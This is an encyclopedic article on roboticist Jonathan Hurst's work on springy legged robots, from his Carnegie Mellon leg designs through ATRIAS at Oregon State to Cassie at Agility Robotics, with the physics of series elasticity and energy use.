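# Jonathan Hurst: from legged robots at Carnegie Mellon to Agility Robotics

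## Carnegie Mellon: building legs with springs, to 2008

Jonathan Hurst is an American roboticist who designs legged robots. He is a professor at Oregon State University and co-founded Agility Robotics with Damion Shelton, a fellow Carnegie Mellon graduate. The company makes Digit, a humanoid robot with legs, a torso and arms, built to work in spaces designed for people. Hurst earned all three of his degrees at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. His Oregon State faculty profile, *Jonathan W. Hurst*, lists a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering (2001), a master's in robotics (2004) and a doctorate in robotics (2008). As a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, advised by Alfred Rizzi, he studied how springy a robot's leg should be and whether metal, fiberglass or software should supply the spring.

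### Why a running leg needs a real spring

Most successful robots of the time were stiff. An industrial arm that welds, paints or places chips on a circuit board has rigid links and gears that give as little as possible, and its controller moves each joint through a series of planned positions, whatever pushes against it. This works well when engineers know in advance where everything will be, but badly in a collision. If the floor is a centimetre higher than planned, a stiff leg keeps driving towards a position inside the floor, and the shock reaches the gears before the controller can respond. Hurst opened his doctoral thesis, *The Role and Implementation of Compliance in Legged Locomotion* (2008), with this contrast. He wrote that animals far outperform the best robots at tasks that involve an impact or a transfer of kinetic energy, such as running or catching a ball.

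Animals have compliance, the springiness in joints or legs that is the opposite of stiffness. When they run, from insects up to large mammals, the centre of mass moves much like a bouncing ball, and tendons do part of the bouncing. The usual description of this is the spring-mass model: a single mass $m$ bouncing on a massless spring leg of stiffness $k$ and resting length $r_0$. In flight only gravity acts on the mass, so its horizontal position $x$ and height $z$ obey

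$$\ddot{x} = 0, \qquad \ddot{z} = -g$$

In stance the toe stays put. With $r$ for the current length of the leg and $\theta$ for its angle from the vertical, the motion follows

$$m\ddot{r} = k(r_0 - r) + m r\dot{\theta}^2 - mg\cos\theta$$

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(m r^2\dot{\theta}\right) = mgr\sin\theta$$

In the first equation, the spring and the mass's swing around the toe push the mass away from the toe, while gravity pulls it back. The second is the equation of an upside-down pendulum. Stance ends when the leg returns to its resting length, and the mass is in flight again. The model loses no energy, because the leg has no mass to lose energy on impact and the spring returns all the energy it stores. The ratio of $k$ to $m$ also sets the rhythm of the bounce, so a leg with the wrong stiffness will resist the stride its controller commands.

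A motor can imitate a spring if software measures how far the joint has moved and commands a proportional force, $f = kx$. Many engineers with a background in industrial robots built legs this way. In *Go for a walk?*, a profile in the trade magazine *Machine Design* (Mraz, 2007), Hurst objected that on impact "the motor's inertia dominates the behavior of the system". The motor's spinning metal rotor cannot change speed instantly, so for the first moments after touchdown the leg behaves like a heavy weight, whatever the software commands.

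Hurst and Rizzi put numbers on this in *Series Compliance for an Efficient Running Gait*, an article in IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine (2008). Take a robot of mass $M$ with no spring, landing at speed $V$ with its rotor at rest. The gears tie rotor and body together, so at touchdown the rotor has to jump to a matching speed. If $I$ is the rotor's inertia and $\rho$ the radius of an imaginary pulley that turns its rotation into straight-line motion of the leg, the rotor counts as an extra mass of $I/\rho^2$. Momentum carries over, which leaves body and rotor sharing a speed of $MV/(M + I/\rho^2)$. Of the kinetic energy $T_0$ before landing, the collision destroys

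$$T_{\text{loss}} = \frac{I}{M\rho^2 + I}\,T_0$$

For a typical humanoid gear motor, the extra mass can approach the mass of the whole robot. Half the energy of the fall is then lost at every step, even before friction. The loss is this large because the motor's inertia, as felt at the joint, grows with the square of the gear ratio. The 31.5-to-1 reduction on one of Hurst's later legs multiplied it by nearly a thousand. A motor with very low inertia would also solve the problem, but Hurst and Rizzi thought it hard to build one with enough torque.

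Their remedy was series elasticity, a physical spring placed between a motor and the part it moves. The spring absorbs the shock while the motor's rotor changes speed, and it also stores and returns most of the energy. Their example was a 30 kg robot hopping 25 cm high on a leg with a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre, which must store about 75 J and deliver a peak of roughly 1 kW. A 75-gram piece of the fiberglass used in archery bows can do that. An electric motor with a continuous output of 600 W weighs about 2.2 kg without its electronics and batteries.

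The choice of spring matters, though. When a motor imitates a spring of stiffness $K_c$ in series with a real one of stiffness $K$, the motor's share of the power is $K/(K_c + K)$. If the real spring has the stiffness that the gait needs, the motor only has to hold still ($K_c$ goes to infinity), so it does no mechanical work, although it still draws current to hold its position. If the spring is badly chosen, the motor has to make up the difference, and energy is lost in the gears, motor and battery both on the way in and on the way out. The calculation ignores rotor inertia, so it makes the motor look better than it is.

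Several earlier robots had springy legs. Marc Raibert's Leg Laboratory, which began at Carnegie Mellon around 1980 and moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1986, had built a two-legged robot that could do front flips on air springs supplied by a large external compressor. The robot could adjust the air pressure in its legs, which affected their stiffness. The Bowleg Hopper, also from Carnegie Mellon, and McGill University's ARL Monopod II ran very efficiently on leg springs and electric motors. MIT's Spring Flamingo also had series elasticity, but its springs were mainly for measuring force and stored little energy. Honda's Asimo had no springs. Hurst set out to build an electric leg with a large fiberglass spring whose stiffness the robot could change as it ran.

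### AMASC and BiMASC: stiffness on demand

The best stiffness for a leg depends on the gait and the ground, and animals adjust theirs. In *Physically Variable Compliance in Running*, Hurst and Rizzi (2004) conjectured that a leg with mechanically adjustable stiffness would run more efficiently and robustly over a range of speeds and terrains. They supported this with observations from biomechanics, qualitative argument and a simulation.

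The hardware behind the simulation was the Actuator with Mechanically Adjustable Series Compliance, or AMASC, a single joint bolted to a bench. *An Actuator with Mechanically Adjustable Series Compliance* (Hurst, Chestnutt and Rizzi, 2004) described its design and first tests. Joel Chestnutt also co-wrote the later paper on the leg developed from it. Two fiberglass springs pulled the joint in opposite directions, as the biceps and triceps pull on an elbow. One motor controlled the knee's position and the other its stiffness, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's project page, *Actuator with Mechanically Adjustable Series Compliance*.

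Tightening both springs at once is called co-contraction, and it changes the stiffness only if the springs are nonlinear. With ordinary linear springs of stiffness $K$, a pretension $p$ and a joint movement $x$, the two pulls are $K(p+x)$ and $K(p-x)$. Their difference is $2Kx$, and $p$ has dropped out. If instead each spring's force rises with the square of its stretch, the difference is

$$K(p+x)^2 - K(p-x)^2 = 4Kpx$$

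and the joint acts as a spring of stiffness $4Kp$. Double the pretension and the joint becomes twice as stiff. In the AMASC a small motor set $p$, and a large motor did the work of moving the joint. A mechanical differential, a device that adds two motions together much as a car's axle does, kept the two jobs apart. Hurst designed the mechanism so that a basic mathematical model could predict its behaviour, and over a range of forces and frequencies the model and the device matched closely.

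*Design and Philosophy of the BiMASC, a Highly Dynamic Biped* (Hurst, Chestnutt and Rizzi, 2007) next described a two-legged robot based on the same principle, though the prototype had only one leg and moved in a single vertical plane. According to Mraz's profile, one motor controlled the length of the leg, another its angle, and a third its stiffness. Steel cables and five differentials made of pulleys carried the motion from the motors, which let Hurst mount the heavy springs on the body and keep the leg light, as the spring-mass model requires. The springs were two slabs of archery-bow composite, each 24 inches long and a quarter of an inch thick. Their cables ran over spiral pulleys, which could be shaped to give the leg almost any relationship between force and movement, including the nonlinear kind that co-contraction needs.

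Hurst told Mraz that he wanted a machine that almost walks itself on level ground. He was inspired by passive dynamics, the motion a machine makes because of its masses, springs and linkages, without active control. Other engineers had built unpowered walkers that relied on passive dynamics alone and moved slowly down a gentle slope. Hurst planned to "wrap a good control system around" the idea so that his robot could also cope with bumps and wind.

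Mraz gave the capacity of the springs as up to 300 J. To get a feel for the figure, suppose that all of it went into lifting a 60 kg body (the weight is an assumption, chosen for the example). The height is energy divided by weight:

$$h = \frac{300}{60 \times 9.81} \approx 0.5 \text{ m}$$

The real leg fell far short of a half-metre jump. Hurst and Rizzi write in the 2008 magazine article that they lifted the machine and threw it at the ground to test its safety stops, then locked the motor shafts and bounced it by hand. The springs were large, but as an opposed pair they did not store enough energy to bounce the robot convincingly into the air.

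Hurst and Rizzi traced the shortfall to the opposed springs. When the joint compresses, only one spring loads, while the other relaxes and gives its energy to the first spring instead of to the joint. They estimated that this cuts the usable storage by about a factor of three. Pretension also uses up part of each spring's travel. If the stiffness is to vary threefold, the joint can move only a third as far as it otherwise could, and the two losses together cut the usable storage by a factor of nine. In the example above, that leaves about 33 J and a hop of less than 6 cm. The springs also strain against each other constantly, which raises friction and requires stronger, heavier parts.

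### Thumper and the best stiffness

So Hurst and Rizzi dropped the opposed springs. The final revision of the design, the Electric Cable Differential (ECD) leg, kept the cables, the large fiberglass springs and the motors in the body, but had no motor for stiffness. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute compares the springs to those of a pogo stick or the tendons of a kangaroo on its project page. One ECD leg became Thumper, a 38 kg hopping robot at Carnegie Mellon with a leg one metre long when fully extended. Two more became MABEL, a two-legged robot at the University of Michigan. In his thesis, Hurst describes Thumper and MABEL as the first running machines to combine a cable drive with series elasticity.

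Thumper hopped steadily in place. Running was harder because each swing of the leg pitched the body. According to the magazine article, the machine also unexpectedly tended to run backwards. A long bar fixed to the torso slowed the pitching and allowed a forward speed of about 1.5 m/s.

The thesis experiment tested whether one leg stiffness used less energy than the others. In 2007 Hurst had planned to hold speed, stride length and height constant while the third motor changed the stiffness. Thumper had no such motor, so he and Rizzi swapped the springs by hand between runs. They first worked out how much energy the springs had to hold for the robot's weight and hopping height, then tried several sets and picked the one that gave the best-looking gait. They then tested sets slightly softer and slightly stiffer. The knee stiffnesses ran from 512 to 585 newton-metres per radian, a spread of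 14 per cent. Much softer springs would have let the leg fold almost to its limit, and very stiff ones made the leg hit the ground so hard that the gait became unstable.

With the robot hopping in place, they recorded the motor's movement and the spring's deflection every millisecond. The deflection gives the force, and multiplying that by the motor's movement gives the mechanical work the motor did. They averaged ten hops at each stiffness. The motor's share of the work during stance stayed between roughly a quarter and a third, and it was lowest at an intermediate stiffness, the same one they had already picked by eye. They speculated that a stiff spring wastes more energy when the toe strikes the ground, while a soft one moves further and so loses more to friction in the cables and pulleys.

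The thesis abstract presents this as a demonstration "that there is an energetically optimal leg stiffness". The evidence is weaker than that wording suggests. Hurst and Rizzi tested one robot, which was not travelling forward, and called the effect "somewhat weak", though they expected a stronger one at speed. The optimal stiffness they found is probably specific to Thumper, since it depends on the amount of friction in the transmission. *Impact of Leg Stiffness on Energy Efficiency in One Legged Hopping* (2025) cites a study of idealised models in which softer legs were always more efficient, and notes that there is still no universal way to calculate the best stiffness.

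The other conclusion went against Hurst's own earlier method of tuning a leg by pulling two springs against each other. He now suggested that this method uses a lot of energy, and that it might take less to fit one well-chosen spring and let the motor behind it alter the leg's behaviour when the gait has to change. On Thumper, swapping springs across the whole range moved the share of each stride spent on the ground from 56 per cent down to 47, whereas using the motor to make the leg act 10 per cent softer or stiffer moved it from 61 per cent down to 36.

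But nobody had compared the designs' total energy use. The experiment counted only mechanical work, so it left out the current a motor uses while holding a load, and Hurst and Rizzi accepted that any active change to the natural bounce wastes some energy. The case against opposed springs rests on the storage calculation and on BiMASC's failure to bounce. That is decent evidence against one way of building an adjustable leg, but weak evidence against adjustable stiffness in general. Hurst and Rizzi acknowledged this, calling their choice "a subjective engineering decision" that a better mechanism might overturn. Engineers are still working on adjustable legs. *Tunable Leg Stiffness in a Monopedal Hopper for Energy-Efficient Vertical Hopping* (2025) describes a one-legged robot with adjustable hardware, built to test whether soft legs suit soft ground and stiff legs suit hard ground.

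### MABEL at Michigan

Thumper stayed in Pittsburgh, where it was used to study springs. MABEL, which Hurst designed as part of his doctoral research, went to the laboratory of Jessy Grizzle, a professor at Michigan who works on the mathematics of feedback control for walking machines. Grizzle's group got MABEL to walk and run there. Press accounts sometimes confuse the two places. Machine Design's *Getting Robots to Walk*, for example, places Grizzle's project at Carnegie Mellon and describes MABEL as designed and built there.

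One reason Grizzle wanted it was that RABBIT, the two-legged robot he had used in earlier experiments, had no springs and never sustained a stable run. Sreenath (2011), in *Feedback Control of a Bipedal Walker and Runner with Compliance*, a dissertation that Grizzle supervised, attributes this partly to the missing compliance. MABEL had two legs with knees and a torso that held all four of its motors. A boom kept it from falling sideways. In 2008 it had managed only tentative walking. By 2011 it had walked at 1.5 m/s, a record for a two-legged robot, and run at 3.06 m/s, a record for one with knees.

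It was also energy-efficient. Its mechanical cost of transport, the energy used per unit of weight and distance, was about a third of RABBIT's and a twelfth of Asimo's, and within a factor of three of a human's. The Michigan controllers were partly responsible. A walking gait that Sreenath optimised for energy was more than twice as efficient as one the group had designed by hand, with the same springs. For running, Sreenath added active force control alongside the physical spring, dividing the work between spring and motor in a way close to what Hurst and Rizzi had recommended in 2008. Hurst had by then moved to Oregon State, where he was working on another two-legged robot with springs, ATRIAS.

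## Oregon State: a new laboratory and the robot ATRIAS, 2008 to 2016

Hurst joined Oregon State University, in Corvallis, in 2008. He became director of its Dynamic Robotics Laboratory and co-founded its Robotics Institute. According to his university staff profile, *Jonathan Hurst*, his research ranges from working with animal data and simulations to building legged robots and experimenting on them. The profile also lists a 2012 Breakthrough Innovators award from the magazine *Popular Mechanics* and the engineering college's 2014 award for young faculty. In those years his laboratory was developing ATRIAS, a human-sized robot that eventually walked and ran without a boom to hold it up.

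The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, supported the work with a four-year, $4.7 million grant, according to Oregon State University. The National Science Foundation and the Human Frontier Science Program, an international funder of biology, also paid for parts of it. Oregon State built three robots in the series. Hurst's laboratory worked with one, and Grizzle's group at Michigan had another, which it called MARLO. The third went to Hartmut Geyer at Carnegie Mellon, who had helped show in 2006 that the spring-mass model can describe walking as well as running.

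### A robot built to fit its model

Hurst told Machine Design that he wanted to start from the spring-mass model, build a machine that moved like it, and then run the model's simple controller on the machine. Engineers usually build a robot first, measure how the hardware behaves, and then write a controller for it. ATRIAS stands for "Assume The Robot Is A Sphere", after a joke about a mathematician who simplifies a problem too far.

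The first ATRIAS had one leg and a cable drive like MABEL's. Two such drives would have taken up too much room, so the team used harmonic drives for the two-legged version. These gears are compact but waste a good deal of energy. Hurst wanted a gear ratio of 23 to 1, but the smallest that fitted was 50 to 1. This made the rotors' inertia at the joint nearly five times what he had planned, which made the springs more important.

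Each leg is a parallelogram of light carbon-fiber tubes, called a four-bar linkage. Two motors sit at the hip, and each turns one of the upper bars through a fiberglass plate spring. Suppose the two bars make angles $q_1$ and $q_2$ with the vertical, and the thigh and shin both have length $\ell$. Then the angle $\theta$ of the whole leg and its length $r$ from hip to toe are

$$\theta = \frac{q_1 + q_2}{2}, \qquad r = 2\ell\cos\left(\frac{q_2 - q_1}{2}\right)$$

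The leg swings when both motors turn the same way and gets longer or shorter when they turn in opposite directions. As in Hurst's earlier designs, the heavy parts stay out of the leg. Ramezani, Hurst and colleagues put the legs at less than 5 per cent of the robot's mass in *Performance Analysis and Feedback Control of ATRIAS, A 3D Bipedal Robot*, but the Technical University of Munich's *Springs instead of muscles* gives 10 per cent. Hurst wanted the springs to store about 100 J, enough to lift the 60 kg robot by 17 cm.

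A third motor on each leg moves the leg sideways, bringing the total to six. With one foot on the ground, the robot can move in 13 independent ways, so springs, gravity and momentum govern more than half of its motion.

ATRIAS at first had no feet and walked on pegs. "I don't know how feet work well enough to design a robotic foot," Hurst told Machine Design. He preferred to understand the basic model before adding anything to it. A person standing still constantly makes small corrections by pressing with the toes or heel. ATRIAS couldn't do this on pegs, so it had to keep stepping to stay upright, even in place. It later got small unpowered feet that resisted twisting against the ground. Andy Abate wrote a thesis on the subject in 2014.

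Many people contributed to the robot's design. Jesse Grimes was first author of a 2012 conference paper on it. *ATRIAS*, a 2016 article in the International Journal of Robotics Research, gave a fuller account. Its first author was Christian Hubicki, who worked with Hurst as a postdoctoral scholar, and his co-authors included Grimes, Mikhail Jones, Daniel Renjewski and Abate.

### How birds run over an obstacle

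Monica Daley, who studied animal movement at the Royal Veterinary College in England, provided much of the biology behind the robot. In *Don't break a leg* (Birn-Jeffery, Hubicki and colleagues, 2014), Daley, Hurst and their co-authors asked whether an animal running on uneven ground tries to keep its body moving smoothly or to keep the forces on its legs within safe limits.

A single raised step puts the two aims in conflict. A bird can keep its body level by crouching on the step, but bent legs need more muscle force. If it vaults up instead, it can land with its legs in their usual posture, but its body rises and it has to do extra work. The team ran quail, pheasants, guinea fowl, turkeys and ostriches, weighing from 0.22 kg to 117 kg, along a runway fitted with force plates, which measure how hard a foot pushes on the ground. Step heights ranged from a tenth to a half of a bird's nominal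 leg length, but for safety the ostriches ran over only the lowest step.

All five species handled the step in much the same way, although the researchers had expected small birds to crouch more and large birds to protect their legs. The birds vaulted upwards on the stride before the step, crouched on it by about 39 per cent of its height, and turned the height they had gained into forward speed on the way down. Peak leg forces stayed within 0.35 body weights of those in level running. In a simulation, making the bird return at once to its steady gait required higher forces and more work from the leg. Birn-Jeffery and colleagues concluded that the birds put leg safety and energy economy first, and let the body's motion settle over several strides.

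The birds could see the step and had practised, so the experiment tested planned behaviour, not their reaction to a surprise. The ostrich evidence comes from only four birds and 25 obstacle runs. Despite these limits, the advice to robot builders was to keep robots from falling and to stop insisting on a quick return to a perfect stride.

### Walking without a boom

Hurst's plan to run the model's own controller on the robot only partly worked. Early on, the Oregon State team put a lot of effort into deadbeat control, in which the robot chooses its leg angle at touchdown so that a single step cancels a disturbance completely. This works very well in the ideal model, but on ATRIAS, misplacing a foot by a few centimetres was enough to cause trouble, according to *Walking and Running with Passive Compliance* (Hubicki, Abate and colleagues, 2016). Geyer's group continued with the approach and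 tested it on the Carnegie Mellon robot, as described in Martin, Wu and Geyer's *Experimental Evaluation of Deadbeat Running on the ATRIAS Biped* (2017) and Wu's doctoral thesis, *The Theory, Implementation, and Evaluation of Spring Mass Running on ATRIAS* (2017).

At Oregon State, Siavash Rezazadeh was first author of the 2015 paper on the controller the team used instead. The controller handled everything from stepping in place to walking at 4.3 km/h, without a boom. It kept some insights from the model but relied on a few simple rules, which the team tuned by hand in a detailed simulation. The final version was 880 lines long.

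A separate clock sets the rhythm of each leg. The two clocks are half a cycle apart and run at the robot's natural bouncing frequency on its springs. The method resembles pushing a child on a swing at regular intervals. Rezazadeh and Hurst (2020) later proved in *Control of ATRIAS in three dimensions* that this scheme gives stable vertical motion.

For each step, the control software calculates the foothold that would keep the robot moving at its current velocity, then shifts it slightly to speed the robot up or slow it down. An operator suggests a direction with a video game controller but does not choose the steps.

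The foot then comes straight down, and the motors keep driving it downward as if the ground were not there. The ground stops the foot, the springs bend, and their force holds the robot up. The robot never has to detect the moment of landing, which is difficult because a contact switch bounces, a force sensor takes time to respond, and on soft soil or loose boards there may be no single moment to detect. Once the leg is carrying weight, the hip motors also use it to keep the torso upright, as far as they can without risking the foot slipping.

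The last rule departs furthest from the model, which loses no energy and so cannot get rid of what a shove adds. The team therefore set the motors to yield, so that about half of the leg's give came from the motors and half from the springs. Yielding motors soak up energy, and the leg puts some back by extending in the second half of each step. A simplified calculation shows why this steadies the robot. If each step removes a fraction $d$ of the energy $E$ in the gait and the leg adds a fixed amount $\Delta E$, then

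$$E_{n+1} = (1-d)E_n + \Delta E$$

The energy settles at $\Delta E/d$, and any excess is multiplied by $1-d$ with every step. If $d$ is 0.3, about a third of a disturbance remains after three steps, even though the controller never measures it. The birds also extended their legs late in the step and let disturbances fade over several strides.

The team added these rules one at a time. At first ATRIAS was attached to a boom, and someone had to push it from step to step. Further rules let it push off by itself, step in place, and change speed. The team removed the boom only after ATRIAS could handle obstacles while attached to it.

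### Kicks, dodgeballs and seven live shows

The team then put ATRIAS through deliberately rough tests. In the laboratory it walked at 1.8 m/s over a random stack of plywood up to 9.5 cm high. It also climbed onto a 15 cm platform and down again in 11 consecutive trials. In one of them it landed on the point of its toe and recovered. Outdoors it walked up and down a 15-degree slope. It had no cameras or other sensors to detect the ground ahead. People also threw dodgeballs at it and kicked it in the torso while it was stepping in place. The hardest kick it survived delivered about 60 kg·m/s, enough to knock a 60 kg robot from rest to 1 m/s instantly. The team estimated that figure by reproducing the kick in simulation.

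ATRIAS reached a top speed of 2.5 m/s, short of the 4 m/s Hurst had hoped for. Above about 2 m/s, both feet briefly left the ground, for an average of 30 milliseconds, so it was just barely running. MABEL had been faster, but its boom made running much easier.

In June 2015 the team took ATRIAS to the DARPA Robotics Challenge in Pomona, California, a contest for disaster-response robots. ATRIAS did not compete, but it gave seven shows over two days at the accompanying exhibition, in which it walked on rough ground, ran, and was kicked and hit with dodgeballs. Most of the competing robots kept a flat foot on the ground and planned each step to avoid tipping over, which is hard to do at speed or on ground of unknown shape.

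ATRIAS did not fall in any of its shows in Pomona, according to Hubicki and colleagues. Sensor glitches had brought it down a couple of times in its first outdoor test, where a safety harness caught it. The harness was also there in Pomona, but it hung slack. The clean record is a little less impressive because the team had switched off many of the robot's automatic stops before the shows. These stops were its only response to a fault, even an overheating motor, and they cut the power and made it collapse.

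Hubicki and colleagues acknowledge that the robot had great difficulty standing still. It had no motor to twist the leg about its long axis, so it could not turn by itself, and someone had to steer it with a carbon tube attached to its torso. It started from a hanging position and dropped when switched off. Hurst explained in ASME's *The Robot Walk* that it had a tether because it "breaks badly" when it falls. The team wanted the next robot to have feet that could help with balance, a motor for turning, and a body sturdy enough to survive a crash. They also advised other engineers to test small changes quickly, and to be wary of controlling the most visible feature of a gait, such as the path of the body, when it may be a by-product of something simpler.

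### How human was the walk?

In October 2015 Oregon State University announced "the most realistic robotic implementation of human walking dynamics" ever achieved. "We've basically demonstrated the fundamental science of how humans walk," Hurst said. The announcement was based on a study led by Renjewski, who had moved to Munich that May. *Exciting Engineered Passive Dynamics in a Bipedal Robot* (Renjewski, Spröwitz and colleagues, 2015), the paper on that study, claims only the first spring-mass walking on a two-legged robot.

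The measurements support that narrower claim fairly well. In *ATRIAS*, the design team reported that the robot reproduced the motion of a person's centre of mass in hopping and, for the first time, in walking. That is an achievement because stiff-legged models of walking miss features that springy ones capture. For example, when a person walks, the force under each foot rises to two peaks with a dip between them, and *Incorporating Human-Inspired Ankle Characteristics in a Forced-Oscillation-Based Reduced-Order Model for Walking* (2025) reports that a spring-mass model can reproduce this pattern.

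The path of the centre of mass, however, is only one part of how humans walk. ATRIAS had no working ankles, and its legs do not resemble any animal's. The model is also an approximation, and the bird study gives a reason to doubt that it is complete. In running birds, the force on the leg peaks early, between 20 and 45 per cent of the way through the step. A model that conserves energy cannot produce this lopsided curve, and Birn-Jeffery and colleagues had to add damping and a motor to their model to fit it.

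The evidence for human-like motion and the evidence for robustness also come from different controllers. Renjewski's controller made ATRIAS follow the spring-mass model. The controller that withstood the kicks in Pomona used the model's rhythm but added damping, clocks and hand tuning. Hurst's claim is therefore too strong, though ATRIAS did show that a machine can share an important feature of human walking and that springy legs can cope with rough ground the robot cannot see.

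### Where the energy went

The 2015 announcement also described ATRIAS as three times more energy-efficient than any other human-sized two-legged robot. The usual measure is the cost of transport, which for a walker of weight $mg$ using power $P$ at speed $v$ is

$$c = \frac{P}{mgv}$$

This measure has no units, so it can be used to compare a quail with a humanoid. Hubicki and colleagues measured a total of 1.3 for ATRIAS at 1.6 m/s, including its computer and electronics, so the robot drew about 1.2 kW. Their estimate for Honda's ASIMO was 3.2, about two and a half times as high. But *An Overview on Principles for Energy Efficient Robot Locomotion* (Kashiri, Abate and colleagues, 2018), which Hurst co-wrote, puts humans at 0.2 and ASIMO at about 2, which would make ATRIAS only one and a half times as efficient as ASIMO. These figures make "three times" hard to defend, and "any other" robot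 even harder, though ATRIAS did use less energy than ASIMO, the best-known humanoid of its day.

Its ability to recover from kicks probably made it less efficient. In a short early report, also titled *ATRIAS*, Renjewski, Spröwitz and Hurst had found an electrical cost of transport about three times that of a human, which they put at between 0.2 and 0.4. That test was on a boom and at lower speeds, so the comparison is loose, but a controller that steadies the robot by absorbing energy has to keep replacing that energy. Even stepping on the spot emptied the 444 watt-hour battery in about half an hour, an average draw of nearly 900 W.

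The main design fault was in the legs themselves. While a leg carries the robot's weight, the ground pushes back along it with a force $F$. To keep the leg from folding, the two hip motors must apply equal and opposite torques,

$$\tau = F\ell\sin\left(\frac{q_2 - q_1}{2}\right)$$

Meanwhile the body is moving forward over the foot, so the leg is swinging backwards and both motors are turning the same way at speed $\omega$. One motor pushes in the direction it turns and supplies power $\tau\omega$, while the other pushes against the direction it turns, so it acts as a brake and absorbs the same amount. The leg as a whole therefore does no work, but the battery still has to power the driving motor.

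A rough calculation assumes that one leg carries the robot's full weight, the thigh and shin are half a metre each, the leg length is 0.9 m and the speed is 1.6 m/s. The torque is then about 130 newton-metres, and one motor supplies about 230 W that the other absorbs. That is nearly a fifth of the robot's total power draw at that speed. In principle the braking motor could act as a generator and return some of the power, but most of it would be lost on the way back through the harmonic drive.

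The four-bar leg had been chosen because it was light and moved like the model, but neither criterion tested whether its motors worked against each other. In *Mechanical Antagonism in Legged Robots* (2016), Abate, Hurst and Ross Hatton developed a general method for measuring this problem. Engineers often add up the power that a leg delivers to the ground, which hides any opposition between the motors. Abate, Hurst and Hatton looked at each motor's power separately and devised a score for how evenly a mechanism shares the load and how little its motors oppose each other. The score depends only on the geometry of the leg and the task, so a designer can use it before choosing any motors. They applied it to a running leg and found a better arrangement of the joints. According to Kashiri and colleagues, the legs of Cassie, the next robot to come out of this work, share the load between their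 motors in this way.

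## Founding Agility and building Cassie, 2015 to 2022

Hurst founded Agility Robotics in late 2015 with Damion Shelton and Mikhail Jones. He and Shelton had met as doctoral students at Carnegie Mellon, and Hurst later recalled that both had expected legged robots to support a business at some point during their careers. Shelton went on to co-found a 3D imaging company, which he left in 2012. Jones was Hurst's student at Oregon State and the lead developer of ATRIAS's control software, according to the start-up research publisher Contrary Research. At Agility, Shelton handled the business side, Jones was chief engineer, and Hurst was chief technology officer while remaining a professor. Hurst had told the university from the start that he meant to go into business eventually, according to *I, Robot*, an Oregon Business profile written as Cassie went on sale.

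Agility's first product came out of Hurst's university laboratory. According to Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics Profile*, the laboratory developed ATRIAS and Cassie between 2009 and 2016, and Agility licensed both robots to sell commercially. DARPA had funded Cassie with a 16-month, $1 million grant. The company's seed money came from Coal Hill Ventures (a Pittsburgh robotics investor), the Oregon Nanoscience and Microtechnologies Institute, and the Willamette Angel Conference. Hurst told Oregon Business that Coal Hill was eager to invest when Cassie was still only a computer drawing. When Agility later raised $8 million, Oregon State University put the company's total funding at $8.792 million, which means it had raised only about $0.8 million before then.

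Hurst said in *A New Way of Walking*, an article in the university's research magazine, Terra, that his years as a professor "were of no help at all" in starting a business. The founders got advice from the university's Advantage Accelerator. Its director, Mark Lieberman, wanted them to concentrate on what the robot did best, which was getting from one place to another, not turning door knobs, so Cassie had legs and no arms.

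### Cassie's legs

Cassie stands about a metre tall and weighs 31 kg, roughly half as much as ATRIAS. It has ten motors, compared with six on ATRIAS. *Feedback Control of a Cassie Bipedal Robot* (Gong, Hartley and colleagues, 2018) describes seven joints in each leg. Three motors at the hip tilt the leg sideways, turn it left or right, and swing it forwards and backwards. A fourth bends the knee and a fifth tilts the foot. The other two joints have no motors and belong to a four-bar linkage in which one bar is a leaf spring, a strip that bends under load.

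Below the knee come a shin and then another long segment, the tarsus, which in a person is part of the foot. When the spring is unloaded, the linkage holds the tarsus at a fixed angle of 13 degrees to the thigh. Bending the knee therefore folds the joint below it as well, and a single motor sets the length of the whole leg. If $q$ is the angle by which the knee is bent, the Michigan group's formula for the distance $L$ from hip to foot, slightly rounded, is

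$$L \approx 1.03\cos\left(\frac{q}{2}\right) \text{ metres}$$

This arrangement removes the worst fault of ATRIAS, whose hip motors worked against each other. Suppose that the leg keeps its length and swings backwards while the ground pushes along it with a force $F$. The line of the force passes through the hip, so the hip motor turns but needs no torque. The knee motor needs a torque of

$$\tau \approx 0.515\,F\sin\left(\frac{q}{2}\right)$$

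but does not turn. Power is torque times speed, so neither motor does any mechanical work, and neither acts as a brake on the other. With Cassie's full weight on one leg 0.9 m long, the knee has to hold about 76 newton-metres. A real step is messier than this, since the leg changes length and the hip also has to steady the body, and the knee motor still draws current. ATRIAS had got by because its motors were more than twice as large as they needed to be, according to Oregon State University's *Robots*, an episode of the engineering college's podcast.

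The other changes let Cassie do things ATRIAS could not. Motors that turn the legs at the hip let Cassie steer, so nobody had to guide it with a tube. Powered feet let it stand still and squat. The feet are too narrow to stop the robot tipping sideways, so on one leg it still has to step to keep its balance in that direction. Agility also sealed the machine against rain and snow, and Oregon State University reported that it could take "a pretty good fall without breaking".

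With its short thigh, long lower leg and small toes, Cassie looks a lot like an ostrich. Gong and colleagues write that the cassowary, a flightless bird from New Guinea, inspired both its shape and its name. Hurst told Oregon Business that the bird inspired only the name, which the team chose because of how the robot had turned out. By his account, they were looking for a leg with compliance in the right place and no opposing motors, and the result was an animal-like leg. He suspects that birds may have this shape for similar mechanical reasons.

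Cassie's likeness to a bird goes beyond appearance. *OstrichRL* (2021), a study built around a simulated ostrich, found that a model of Cassie could reproduce poses recorded from real ostriches fairly accurately, although it was unstable when it had to perform the movements under simulated physics. But Hurst's group had studied running birds for years before it designed Cassie, so the result doesn't independently test whether good engineering leads to a leg like a bird's.

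### A robot for other laboratories

Hurst wanted legged robots to carry packages from a van to the doorstep, but Cassie was far from ready for that. He called it "by no means a Toyota" and hoped that academic customers would be more forgiving than commercial ones. Agility therefore offered it to laboratories that studied legged locomotion, at about $250,000 each, and sold more than ten. Ten robots at that price would bring in $2.5 million, a useful sum for a company that had raised less than $1 million, but also a sign of how small the market was.

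Agility delivered the first Cassies to Michigan, Caltech and Harvard in late August and early September 2017. Grizzle's group at Michigan received serial number 001 and had its own controller running six weeks later. Before Cassie, most groups had worked on their own robots, which made it hard to tell whether a better result came from the controller or the robot. The three ATRIAS robots had partly solved this problem.

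Gong and colleagues first computed seven efficient gaits, for speeds from 0.5 m/s backwards to 1 m/s forwards, taking about three minutes for each. The controller blended these gaits to suit the robot's current speed, then adjusted where the foot landed to speed the robot up or slow it down. Cassie used this controller to walk on grass, snow, sand and burning brush, and a separate standing controller to ride a Segway. In soft sand, a foot could tilt by 30 degrees as it sank without upsetting the gait, because the controller did not use the ankle of the supporting leg for balance.

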